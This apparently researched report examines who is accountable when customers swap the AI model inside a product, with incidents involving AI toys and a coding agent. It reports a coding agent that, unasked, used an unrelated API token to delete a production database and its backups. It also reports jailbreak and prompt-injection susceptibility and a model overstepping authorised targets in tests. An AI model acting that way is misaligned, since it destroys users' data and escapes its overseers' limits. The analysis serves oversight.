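# Accountability for model behaviour when customers can swap a product's underlying AI model

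## Products that let customers choose the model, and who is involved

Many software products that use a large language model are now model-agnostic, meaning they don't depend on one particular model. A coding assistant or a recruitment tool may run on a model from OpenAI this month and one from Google the next, and in many cases the customer chooses the model. The product vendor builds and sells the application, while a different company, the model developer, usually trains the model and releases it or sells access to it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used AI agents, which are programs in which a model plans and carries out a task over several steps. It found that 9 of the 13 agents for business workflows let the customer select the model. Nearly all 30 agents rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google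 respectively, which limits the choice.

When such a product goes wrong, the buyer has to work out whom to approach. The vendor did not make the model, and the model's developer may never have heard of the product. The buyer, by picking the model, may have created a combination that nobody had tested. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) traces the difficulty to control being split among organisations that each supply a component: an update by one can break a product that another sells, and the seller may be unable to undo the effect without changing suppliers.

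### The parts of an AI application

The model receives text and produces either text or a request to use a tool. Its developer's training determines most of what it can do and how it tends to respond. If someone fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, whoever chooses those examples also shapes its behaviour.

The company that supplies the servers a model runs on, called the model host, may not be the company that developed it. GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that sells the coding assistant Copilot, gets Anthropic's Claude models from Amazon, Google and Anthropic itself. Hosts often filter a model's inputs and outputs. The default filters on Microsoft's Azure cloud cover four kinds of content (hate and fairness, self-harm, sexual content and violence) and catch text rated medium severity or above. Customers can adjust the settings, but Microsoft gives full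 control only to a closed group of approved customers, and it offers no filtering for certain types of model in its catalogue. A new model can therefore have weaker filters than the old one, or none if the customer runs it on its own machines and doesn't install any.

The vendor usually writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the product sends to the model before the user's input. Customers can often add their own instructions.

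Tools let the model act outside the conversation, for example by searching a database, editing a file or making a payment. The vendor normally builds the connections, and the customer's administrators decide which files and accounts the tools can reach. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises organisations to enforce limits on risky actions through tool access rather than in the prompt. An agent without access to a payment tool cannot pay anyone, whereas an instruction not to pay works only if the model follows it. This matters more in a product whose model can change, because the permissions stay the same but the new model may follow instructions less reliably.

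Guardrails are filters or rules outside the model that block or change inputs, outputs or actions. The vendor sets them in most products. GitHub, for instance, passes prompts and answers through its own content filters whether the model comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A rule that a person must approve an action beforehand serves the same purpose, but the customer's staff give the approval.

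Monitoring consists of records of what the user asked, what the model produced and which tools it used. The vendor, the host and the customer may each keep some of these records, and possibly none of them has the full set.

Engineers call most of this surrounding software the harness, though they define it differently. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) counts instructions and guardrails as the harness and lists tools and environment separately, while Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, includes the handling of tools, memory and permissions. Both conclude that behaviour depends on the model and its surroundings together. Anthropic, as a model developer, has some interest in this conclusion because it spreads the blame. Liu, writing for the United Nations University, has no such stake, and cites a coding test on which GPT-3.5 rose from 48.1% to 95.1%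 correct once engineers wrapped it in software that called it repeatedly. A vendor that has tested its product with only one model therefore knows less about how the product behaves with others.

### Four ways the model can change

A model swap replaces the model and leaves the rest of the product as it was. It can come about in four ways.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the model | Who pays for the model | Who is placed to log requests |
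|---|---|---|---|
| Model menu | The customer, from the vendor's list | The vendor, out of what the customer pays it | The vendor and the host |
| Bring your own key | The customer, from what its own account with a developer or host offers | The customer, directly | The developer or host; the vendor only if requests cross its servers |
| Bring your own model | The customer, who hosts, fine-tunes or selects the model itself | The customer, mostly as the cost of running it | The customer, and any cloud host it rents |
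| Change by the vendor | The vendor | The vendor, out of what the customer pays it | The vendor and the host |

GitHub Copilot lets users choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to GitHub, an employee's options depend on the subscription, the program in which Copilot runs and any restrictions the employer has set. The customer pays GitHub, which has its own agreements with model developers and hosts.

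In GitHub Copilot, whether a model's developer keeps customer data depends on the model. Anthropic has agreed to retain no data from its generally available features in Copilot, except with Claude Fable 5. For that model, it keeps prompts and outputs to run classifiers that detect harmful use, and a business customer has to enable the model before staff can use it. Moonshot receives no data from the use of its Kimi K2.7 Code in Copilot. Anyone can download that model's weights (the numbers that training produced), and GitHub and Microsoft run it on servers they manage. GitHub chose to offer the model but leaves some of the testing to customers. It warns that the model "may be less aligned than other Copilot models", with a higher risk of harmful content, and tells customers to conduct their own evaluations before enabling it.

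Copilot also lets customers bring their own key, the credential that identifies their account with a model developer or host. The developer or host bills the customer directly, and the usage does not count against Copilot's quotas, as GitHub's *Bring your own language model key in VS Code now available* (2026) explains. The usage records available depend on who enters the key. If an administrator enters it for the whole company, an option GitHub still labels a preview, requests pass through GitHub's servers and the company gets full usage figures. If an individual enters a key in the coding program on their own computer, the program contacts the model provider directly, and GitHub learns of the usage only from telemetry, the reports that some versions of the program send back. An employer who relies on Copilot's dashboard could miss much of this traffic, because GitHub gets the fullest data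 only when users have telemetry switched on.

GitHub recommends the company-wide form as the default, and lets organisations disable individual keys in code editors. The company-wide form also accepts models the customer has fine-tuned. GitHub makes no promise about how well these models work, and tells customers to test them and review their outputs carefully before relying on them.

Bring your own model takes the vendor further out of the picture. GitLab, a competitor of GitHub, sells a version of its Duo assistant that customers can run entirely on their own infrastructure, including the gateway program that relays requests to the model. According to GitLab's *Self-hosted models*, prompts and responses stay inside the customer's network. For billing, GitLab receives an identifier for the installation, an identifier for the user, a count of calls and a time. It does not record which model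 the customer uses. (A customer can still point the gateway at a model on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, in which case that host handles the prompts.)

GitLab publishes a list of models that its self-hosted product supports, but customers are responsible for vetting them. For the models it supplies itself, GitLab requires developers to show that they have taken steps against bias in the training process, and requires hosts to hold security certifications. These rules don't apply to companies whose models GitLab only supports in the self-hosted product. Customers do gain control over when the model changes. In the guide *Bring Your Own Model (BYOM) for Azure AI Applications*, Microsoft architect Pandey (2026) notes that upgrading such a model means deploying it again, so a change of model is a deliberate act by someone in the organisation.

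A vendor can also change the model on its own initiative, for example by automatically routing each request. GitHub Copilot's "Auto" setting picks a model based on the difficulty of the task and which models are available at that moment, within the limits that the customer's administrators have set. GitHub gives paying customers a 10% discount on model costs for using it, and users on the free and student plans have no other option. The set of models may change over time, and on individual plans it may include models still under evaluation unless the user opts out. Users can see which model produced each response by hovering over the response in the chat window, according to GitHub's *About Copilot auto model selection*.

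Customers who accept GitLab's default model get whichever model GitLab currently considers best, and it "can change without notice". Choosing a specific model avoids unannounced changes, but if that model becomes unavailable, the feature stops working until somebody selects another.

A vendor can also change the default model and announce the change. In January 2026 Microsoft began to enable Anthropic's models by default in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office work, for most commercial customers outside the European Union, the European Free Trade Association and the United Kingdom. Administrators had a month's notice and could turn the models off. Microsoft promised on-screen indicators wherever Claude was in use, but Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, reported in June that users could not always tell which model they were getting.

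### Responsibility, accountability and liability

People who ask "who is responsible?" after a failure may be asking about responsibility, accountability or liability. Responsibility, in the sense that matters for dividing up work, is a duty to do something, such as testing a model, maintaining a server or reviewing an output. GitLab uses the word this way when it lists setting up and maintaining infrastructure as the responsibility of customers who host their own models. Accountability means having to explain what one did and answer for it. OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* adds that accountability includes acting after a bad outcome to secure a better one in future, and calls for records that let others analyse what the system did. Liability is the legal consequence, which in most of the cases here means having to pay. The OECD also uses "responsibility" more loosely, for a moral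 expectation or for a causal link between an actor and an outcome. Much of the confusion in arguments about AI comes from switching between this looser sense and the duty to do a specific thing.

Testing, explanation and liability can fall to different parties. A contract may require the customer to test a new model, while a regulator demands an explanation from the vendor and a court divides damages between them. In its guidance, IMDA says that an organisation that deploys an agent remains accountable for what the agent does, and advises the organisation to specify each supplier's duties in its contracts. The law may assign these roles differently.

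### The example of an applicant-ranking tool

In a hypothetical case, a vendor sells a tool that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. The vendor tested it with model A, checked the rankings for bias and found them acceptable. An employer buys the tool and replaces A with model B, which it runs on its own servers. B is an open-weight model from another developer that the employer fine-tuned on its own past hiring records. The system prompt, tools and guardrails stay the same, but the tool now ranks women below men with comparable qualifications.

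One existing product of this kind comes from X0PA, a recruitment-software company that IMDA uses as a case study. It gives recruiters a matching score for each candidate and the reasons for the ranking. Recruiters approve the shortlist and the final selection, and can override the tool. X0PA also trains them to recognise typical errors, such as misreading an unusual career path. These safeguards would help in the hypothetical case, but less than they appear to. Recruiters trained to spot model A's mistakes would have had no practice with model B's, and a lower score with a plausible reason beside it does not look like an error. A host's filter for hateful or violent text would probably not block a list of scores, and model B, running on the employer's own servers, may have no such filter.

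Each company can blame another. The vendor never tested B and, if it collects as little data as GitLab does, may not know that the employer uses it. The developer of the original model released it for general use and had no part in the fine-tuning or the ranking. The employer chose and trained B, but relied on the vendor's tests when it bought the tool. The technical cause may also be hard to establish. Hopkins and colleagues compare fine-tuning to a blended soup, because nobody can easily tell from the finished model alone what came from the original and what came from the new data.

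A rejected applicant would most likely complain to the employer, the only company involved that she has dealt with. To answer her properly, the employer would have to run models A and B on the same applications with everything else held constant. The employer has B, the fine-tuning data and the logs, but the vendor has the original bias tests and the results for A, and the swap itself doesn't require the vendor to share them.

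## What changes in behaviour when the model is replaced

Suppose an employer runs models A and B on the same job applications, and only B marks women down. The hiring tool's permissions are the same under both models. But B's training determines what it refuses to do, how readily it makes things up and whose instructions it follows, and the vendor can influence these only from outside the model, with prompts and filters. Some safeguards also worked only because they suited A. For example, a filter written to catch A's typical mistakes still runs after the swap, but it may miss B's if they are different.

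### Refusals

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests. Models differ in which requests they refuse and in how well this training holds up when someone tries to get around it. A vendor can add its own rules in the system prompt, but a product mostly inherits the refusals of whichever model it uses.

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the national standards institute NIST that tests AI models for the US government, published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The testers used publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the DeepSeek models gave detailed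 help with phishing, malware and other restricted uses in 95 to 100% of tests, and the American models in 5 to 12%. On those figures, a company that replaced one of the American models with a DeepSeek model without adding filters would lose nearly all its protection against these prompts.

The comparison may overstate the American models' advantage. TechRepublic reports that CAISI ran the models from their weights on its own machines, but that cannot be true of GPT-5 and Opus 4, whose weights are not public. Filters on their developers' servers may therefore have helped those two. The comparison is still the right one for a customer that hosts DeepSeek itself, because that customer gets the weights without the filters. A customer that reaches DeepSeek through a host with strong filters might see a smaller gap. The models are also more than a year old, and newer ones from either country may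 behave differently.

### Guessing

Models also differ in how often they decline to answer a question instead of guessing. Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests models, asks them factual questions on a broad range of topics. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the hallucination rate is the share where it guessed instead of declining to answer. The figures below come from two of the company's publications, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

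| Model | Developer | Effort setting | Rate of guessing when the model did not know | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | max | 59% | November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | max | 55% | November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | max | 50% | October 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | max | 50% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | high | 11% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | high | 4% | October 2026 |

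The effort setting controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers. All six models ran at their highest settings. For Gemini 4 Argon, that is "high" (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). A customer that picks a lower setting to save money may get a different rate.

A model that guesses less often does not necessarily answer more questions correctly. For every 100 questions, Carbon answered 58 correctly, got about 5 wrong and left 37 unanswered, while Argon answered 48 correctly, got about 2 wrong and left 50 unanswered. A customer moving from Argon to Carbon would therefore get ten more correct answers and two or three more false ones. Whether that makes the product safer depends on what users do with false answers. The change might suit a researcher who checks every claim but might not suit a pharmacy.

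Moving to a newer version of the same model is also a swap, even if the vendor calls it an update. The rate of guessing rose from 50% in GPT-6 Astra to 59% in GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis also tested OpenAI's cheaper model, Sol, as a coding agent in OpenAI's Codex harness at maximum effort. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 3 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol, mostly because of a 14-point drop on a question-answering test, where it was more likely to leave out key facts. The two versions cost the same per token, so a vendor that assumed the higher version number meant a better model could not have learned otherwise from the price.

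### Whose instructions the model follows

A model in a product can receive conflicting instructions from several parties. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec under which its models prioritise messages from OpenAI, then those from the application's developer, then those from the user. Anthropic has its own document for Claude, which it calls a constitution. A vendor that wrote its system prompt for one company's models is relying on that company's training to give the prompt the expected weight.

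In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the same prompts to measure how much this weight varies. They told each model who it was talking to, choosing from 50 descriptions such as "a Christian" or "a socialist", and put this information in either the system prompt or the user's message. They then asked the model to write 200 words about each of the 50 groups, and a separate program scored how negative the text was. For each group described, they took the difference between the most and least negative scores across audiences, then averaged these differences to measure bias.

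In Claude 3.5 Sonnet, bias was 0.335 higher when the audience was stated in the system prompt than in the user's message. The difference was 0.227 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.197 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.127 for GPT-4o and 0.062 for Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B. Placement made practically no difference in GPT-4o mini (−0.003). When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists serve to maintain economic inequality. When the user said the same thing in a message, the model described centrists as people who draw on ideas from both left and right.

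The system prompt in this experiment also told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", and the user's message did not, so some of the effect that Neumann and colleagues attribute to position may come from this extra instruction. This is less of a problem for the comparison between models, which is the one relevant to a swap, because all six received the same wording. The models date from 2024, so the individual figures are a poor guide to current models. In each of the three families, the larger model showed the bigger difference, which suggests that customers should expect the system prompt to have a different effect even when they move to a stronger model from the same developer.

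A second experiment is closer to the applicant-ranking tool. The researchers wrote 40 scenarios in fields such as healthcare and financial services, and each model had to rank four cases by priority. When the system prompt in an organ transplant scenario described the user as Black, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote in imitation slang and ranked the patients A, C, B, D. When the user gave the same information in a message, the model answered in ordinary English and ranked them A, B, C, D. Across the scenarios, explicit information about the user, which had no bearing on the cases, moved the rankings further from the baseline when it was in the system prompt than when it was in a message, except in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The study varied who was asking, not who was being ranked, so it doesn't show that any of these models would discriminate against an applicant.

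Replacing the model can change how well an agent resists instructions planted by an attacker. An attacker can put text in emails, websites or code that the agent reads, instructing it to send out private data or to download and run malicious code. CAISI calls this agent hijacking, also known as indirect prompt injection. The model receives the attacker's words along with the document it was asked to read, and has to recognise that they carry no authority. How well it does so depends largely on its training. In the 2025 comparison, NIST found agents built on DeepSeek models "far more susceptible" to hijacking than agents built on leading American ones, and in 2026 CAISI again described DeepSeek's models as more vulnerable.

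An applicant could attack the ranking tool by hiding an instruction in their CV to rank them first. One model might ignore the instruction while another follows it. The tool's permissions limit what a successful attack can achieve. If the tool can only read applications and return scores, it will produce a bad ranking, but if it can also send email, the attacker may be able to obtain other applicants' details. Swapping the model can therefore make an attack more likely to succeed without changing the worst damage it could do, and an administrator who knows the new model is more vulnerable can compensate by removing some of the tool's permissions.

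### Protections in the developer's own app

Many customers know a model from its developer's chatbot, where the developer adds a system prompt, filters and tools such as web search. A product that reaches the same model through the developer's programming interface may get only some of these. It can be hard to find out which, because developers do not disclose all their instructions. Neumann and colleagues could write their own system prompts through the interfaces but had no access to the developers' prompts. They point out that a vendor who adds instructions usually cannot see what other companies in the chain have added.

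Filters of this kind can be missing even when a developer runs its own model. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that check conversations, to catch requests related to biological weapons. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that, by Anthropic's own account, these classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over about 11 months. Those exchanges did not take place in a customer's product. But since the company that built the filters went that long without them on part of its traffic, a customer should not assume they are running just because the developer's safety documents describe them.

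Missing tools can matter as much as missing filters. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, Anthropic used more than 600 variants of questions about candidates, voting procedures and election dates to test whether its models look up current information. Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of the questions and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%, and Anthropic concluded that users consistently get up-to-date information. That conclusion applies only where the model has a search tool. If a vendor builds a product on Sonnet 4.6 without one, the model answers from its training data, which may predate the current registration deadline.

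Even with search, the answers can be wrong. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, on 63 close races. The testers used Google's autocomplete suggestions as questions, to match what voters type, and had collected 151,872 answers by late October. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports error rates from an October sample. On questions about how to vote, 13.9% of the answers were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. On the same questions, about a third of Claude's answers contained wrong or outdated information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

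These results don't contradict Anthropic's. Anthropic counted how often its models searched, whereas the nonprofit checked what users were told. The model versions may also have differed. The election test doesn't show which model a vendor should put in its own product, because it compared finished services, each with its own instructions, search tool and filters. Microsoft builds its Copilot products partly on other companies' models, so Copilot's error rate may not reflect any single model. A vendor that replaced Claude with a GPT model because of these figures might find that the advantage had come from ChatGPT's search, which its own product would lack.

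### Safeguards fitted to the old model

A customer-service tool might pass a question to staff whenever the model says it doesn't know. Suppose the vendor tested this rule with Gemini 4 Argon. If the rates measured by Artificial Analysis carried over exactly, 96 of every 100 questions the model couldn't answer correctly would go to staff and 4 would get a false answer. With GPT-6.2 Astra instead, 41 would go to staff and 59 would get a false answer. The rule would still work as written, but its usefulness depends on how often the model says it doesn't know when it can't answer correctly.

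Real rates would differ from these, because customers ask about deliveries and refunds and the tool can probably consult the company's documents. The direction of the error is still worrying, because the company might not notice it. Its staff would receive fewer questions and could easily conclude that the new model was better.

Neumann and colleagues found another mistake that a filter could miss. When the system prompt described the user's identity, some models adopted that identity as their own. One reply began "As someone living with a chronic condition, I understand". This was most noticeable in two of the smaller models, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. A vendor might develop a health product, with a system prompt that describes the patient, on a model that never makes this mistake. The vendor would write its filter to stop dangerous advice and would have no reason to check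 for an assistant that claims to be ill. If a customer then switched to a smaller model to save money, the customer would discover the mistake before the vendor did.

A mismatch between the instructions and the new model can also make a product too cautious. If the vendor wrote strict instructions to restrain a permissive model, a replacement that is already cautious may follow them so literally that it refuses legitimate requests. Staff may then work around the tool or weaken the instructions for everyone.

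Neumann and Singh (2026) give a general account of such failures in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*. They use the term "cascade" for the process in which components act on one another's outputs, and argue that the combined effect can go beyond anything a single component does. Their example is a mental-health chatbot that a company provides for its employees. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". The system looks up the employee's recent messages and finds deadlines and late nights. An AI service bought from another company then classifies this as a crisis. A language model receives that classification and a crisis plan, and writes a therapeutic reply. The system ends up treating a remark about a stressful day as a high-priority case, with a formal report on file.

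Each part did roughly what its maker intended. If the company replaced only the crisis-detection service with one that flags crises slightly more readily, more employees would end up with a report on file, even though the model they talk to had not changed. An investigator who tested only that model would find nothing wrong with it.

The paper argues from an invented example rather than an experiment, so it doesn't show how often cascades cause harm. Neumann and Singh also address the common proposal to require open weights so that outsiders can inspect models. They accept that this helps with the model itself, but the filters, prompts and connecting software around it can remain as hidden as before, and the fault in the chatbot example lies in those parts.

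### Swaps that make a product safer

A new model can also remove a danger. After a security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a very hard or unsolvable task and checks whether it oversteps the limits it was set. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without OpenAI's production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the newer model did so in none. Hallucination rates can also fall between versions in the same model family. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

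Keeping the old model therefore has its own risks. A customer that stayed with GPT-5.6 Sol to avoid surprises would also have kept its tendency to stray, and would have had to rely on guardrails to contain it. If vendors had to treat every model change as a hazard, some would leave known faults in place to avoid the extra work.

OpenAI's result should be treated with some caution because the company published it when announcing the model it was selling, and had every reason to train against a failure that had just embarrassed it. The improvement also may not last in later versions. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in November that GPT-6.2 Astra often misjudges what the user wants and that "mission creep" is common. This is one writer's opinion, based partly on other users' reactions, and most of the complaints concern ordinary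 work rather than attacks on unauthorised targets. But a vendor that adopted GPT-6 Astra because of the 0% result and then accepted the update to 6.2 would need to check again whether its product stays within the task.

### What a model's score leaves out

Organisations that compare models try to keep everything else the same. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 in 2026, it ran the model in a standard agent program and set a budget for each task, such as 500,000 weighted tokens (units of text, adjusted for their type) on one software engineering test. It used the settings and system prompt that DeepSeek recommends, and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check its set-up. This is a sound way to compare models, but a vendor's product will have a different agent program, the vendor's own system prompt and probably a much smaller budget, so two models may rank differently in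 the product.

The scores for guessing have the same limit. Artificial Analysis measures how a model handles general factual questions, while many products fetch the relevant documents first and have the model answer from them. The benchmark cannot show whether a model that guesses freely about history will be reliable when it is given the refund policy. It also does not measure the consequences of a wrong answer. A false statement does much more harm when an agent acts on it by cancelling an order than when it appears in a draft that an employee will read.

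Averages also hide differences between groups of users. Gardner reports that in the election test, the AI services refused, failed or gave no answer on 32% of the voting questions asked in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions asked in English. A vendor with Spanish-speaking customers would learn little from an overall score or one based on English questions.

Testing the finished product with the new model in it avoids most of these problems, since it covers how the combination behaves. Neumann and Singh object that such a test doesn't show what caused the outcome. They want auditors to examine the components and their interactions as well, partly because someone has to determine who should repair the fault and who owes the victim a remedy.

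For the applicant-ranking tool, running models A and B on the same applications would show that the swap changed the rankings, but not why B is biased. B might be biased whatever its instructions, which would point to its training and the employer's old hiring records, or only under a system prompt that the vendor wrote for A. To find out, someone would have to run B again with a different prompt. The employer has the model, but the prompt belongs to the vendor, who may not let the employer see or change it.

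## Incidents in products with interchangeable models

### The Kumma teddy bear

Kumma is a $99 teddy bear that uses a commercial language model to answer children. FoloToy, a toymaker in Singapore, shipped it in 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the default model and let buyers select others on a website. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested the bear for the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, and their report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, describes failures under two different models.

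The researchers bought four chatbot toys but could fully test only three, because the fourth would not stay connected to the internet. They asked the toys about guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags. They also raised sex, drugs and violence, first early in a conversation and then in sessions lasting from ten minutes to an hour. The long sessions were the harder test, because OpenAI had acknowledged a few months earlier that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Two of the toys, Curio's Grok (unrelated to xAI's model of that name) and Miko 3, let the researchers set the user's age to 5. Kumma had no age setting.

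With GPT-4o, Kumma told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. In short exchanges about adult topics, it tended to give some information and then change the subject. In longer ones, it discussed sex in explicit detail and brought up sexual topics the researchers had not mentioned. With Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, it explained in four steps how to light a match and added that matches are for grown-ups.

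PIRG did not design the test to show whether the choice of model changed the danger. The researchers give no results for the same questions under both models. They call the Mistral answer "especially detailed", which leaves open whether GPT-4o gave a shorter version. The toys' answers also varied from one attempt to the next, and the researchers present the answers they report as a sample. The results do show that FoloToy's safeguards failed to stop at least one bad answer from each model. Unlike some of its competitors, FoloToy did not claim on its website to have robust safeguards.

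Journalists then mixed up the models. An Ars Technica article, *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, describes Kumma as a bear that uses GPT-4o mini and quotes its remark about matches and grown-ups, but in PIRG's transcript that remark comes from Mistral Large. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) lists advice on finding and lighting matches among the findings that led up to OpenAI's action against FoloToy, so OpenAI may have received some of the blame for a competitor's model.

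Parents would have found it hard to work out which model was responsible for what Kumma said. FoloToy advertised a monitoring dashboard but gave parents no information about how their child used the bear, whereas Curio gave parents full transcripts of their child's conversations. PIRG also found no policy explaining what data FoloToy collects or which companies receive it. A family with a complaint would have had to remember what the bear said and which model they had selected at the time.

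FoloToy was in the best position to prevent the failures. It chose the default model and offered the alternatives, so it could have tested the same conversations with each model before selling the bear. OpenAI also had some ways to prevent them. It told PIRG that its policies require companies to "keep minors safe", that it offers them tools to detect harmful content, and that it monitors its services for violations. PIRG could not tell whether toy companies had to use those tools.

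OpenAI suspended FoloToy about a week after PIRG published its findings. According to *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday* (Pendley, 2026), FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its AI toys, reviewed their safety and strengthened the safeguards. The suspension could affect only OpenAI's models, so a parent who had selected Mistral Large would have needed FoloToy to act.

It is also unclear how well the suspension worked. In March 2026 PIRG found that FoloToy still claimed to offer OpenAI's GPT-5.1, while OpenAI insisted that FoloToy's access was still revoked. In *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, Landymore gives three possible explanations: FoloToy may have made a false claim, opened a new account under another name, or used one of the models whose weights OpenAI has published. In the last case the label would still be wrong, because GPT-5.1 is not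 one of those models. OpenAI did not clear the matter up. Asking the bear which model it uses would not settle the question, because a model's answer about its identity is unreliable and a toy company can tell it what to say.

When PIRG retested Kumma for its 2026 report, the bear cut off inappropriate conversations, even in longer chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). But Pendley notes that PIRG found it less clear than before which model the bear was using. The improvement could have come from a new model, better filters or both. FoloToy can change the software again without families who already own the bear noticing, and they have no way of knowing which change would undo the improvement.

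### What developers ask before they sell access

The dispute over GPT-5.1 raises the question of how easily a toy company can get access to a model. PIRG signed up as a developer with five AI companies and published the results in March 2026. Landymore reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI wanted basic details such as an email address and a credit card number, but asked "no substantive vetting questions". Only Anthropic asked what the testers intended to build and whether it was for minors. The testers then used three of the platforms to build chatbots that imitated an AI teddy bear, each in less than 15 minutes.

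In a later email to supporters, *AI chatbots aren't for kids...so why are they in toys?* (2026), PIRG's Wisconsin branch, WISPIRG, writes that "the AI companies do almost no vetting". It doesn't mention that Anthropic asked questions the other companies did not.

Anthropic's questions are only a modest safeguard, because an applicant can lie. But they create a record of any lie, and they would give Anthropic a list of customers who say they make products for children. Cross, who co-wrote PIRG's report, told Landymore that an AI company should want such a list. If FoloToy did return to OpenAI under another name, OpenAI would have needed to check the applicant's identity, and asking about the product's purpose would not have helped much.

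Model providers can also catch problems after sign-up. OpenAI told PIRG that it runs classifiers on the use of its models and acts against developers who break its rules. PIRG's experiment could not test this, since it measured how quickly someone can build a toy chatbot, not how long the chatbot would stay in use. The Kumma case is the better test, and OpenAI announced that suspension only after PIRG had published.

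The rules for a toy can also change with its model. OpenAI lets several toymakers use its models on condition that they protect children. Google says it forbids developers to use its models in products for minors, yet PIRG found at least five toys advertised online as using Gemini. If a company offered both companies' models in one toy, a parent could switch from a permitted model to a forbidden one with one click, probably without ever learning of the rule.

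### Toys that don't name their model

FoloToy at least told buyers in 2025 which model Kumma used by default. Curio's privacy policy lists OpenAI and Perplexity among the companies that may receive a child's information, but Murray and colleagues could not work out which of those companies' models ran Curio's toy. Neither the Miko 3 robot's packaging nor its product page named a model. The company's website said that a different Miko toy used "GPT", and a case study published by Google implied that Gemini helped filter Miko products.

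Both toys had stronger safeguards than Kumma in PIRG's tests, so a toy can be fairly safe without its maker naming the model. But without that information, a parent who notices that a robot has started to answer questions it used to deflect can't tell whether the company replaced the model. Researchers who repeat an old test face the same problem, because they can't tell whether they are testing the same product. Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group, complained in a letter to toy companies that they disclose too little about their models, guardrails and testing.

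The Smart AI Bunny from Alilo, a plastic toy sold for children as young as 3, gave sexually explicit answers in 2025. That December, Alilo told NBC News that it was carrying out a "rigorous and detailed review". In 2026 the bunny gave sexually explicit answers again, and it also told a researcher where to look for bleach, knives and plastic bags. "Whatever fix Alilo put in place has proven insufficient," PIRG wrote, evidently without knowing what the fix had been. Alilo may have changed the model, adjusted a filter or done very little, and each of these would call for a different remedy.

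Retailers could act without knowing any of this. Belsky (2026) reports in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed the toys that PIRG had flagged in 2026. In Britain, the government, Amazon and eBay began investigating a plush bunny that gave sexualised answers. It was one of at least 28 AI toys on sale there with no evidence of safety testing, according to Mortimer (2026) in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*. But taking a toy off a website does not protect children who already have one. Their families depend on the manufacturer to change the software or on the retailer to warn them.

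### The PocketOS deletion

Researchers went looking for failures in the toys, but PocketOS suffered one during ordinary work. PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage reservations and customers. Its developers used Cursor, a coding product that offers its own models and other companies' models, and they had selected Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud infrastructure company. The founder, Jer Crane, gave the first account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He stressed that PocketOS had picked the most expensive kind of model on offer rather than leaving the choice to Cursor's automatic routing.

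The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes, when it ran into a mismatch in the login credentials. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it looked for an API token, a string of characters that gives a program permission to act on a server. It found one in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a command to delete a storage volume that held the live database. Railway's system deleted the volume and its backups in nine seconds. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from firms that had no record of their bookings.

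Crane published the account on Saturday 25 April 2026 and placed the deletion on the previous afternoon, which was Friday 24 April. AI Incident Database's *PocketOS Production Database Was Reportedly Deleted by Cursor AI Agent* (2026) gives the same date.

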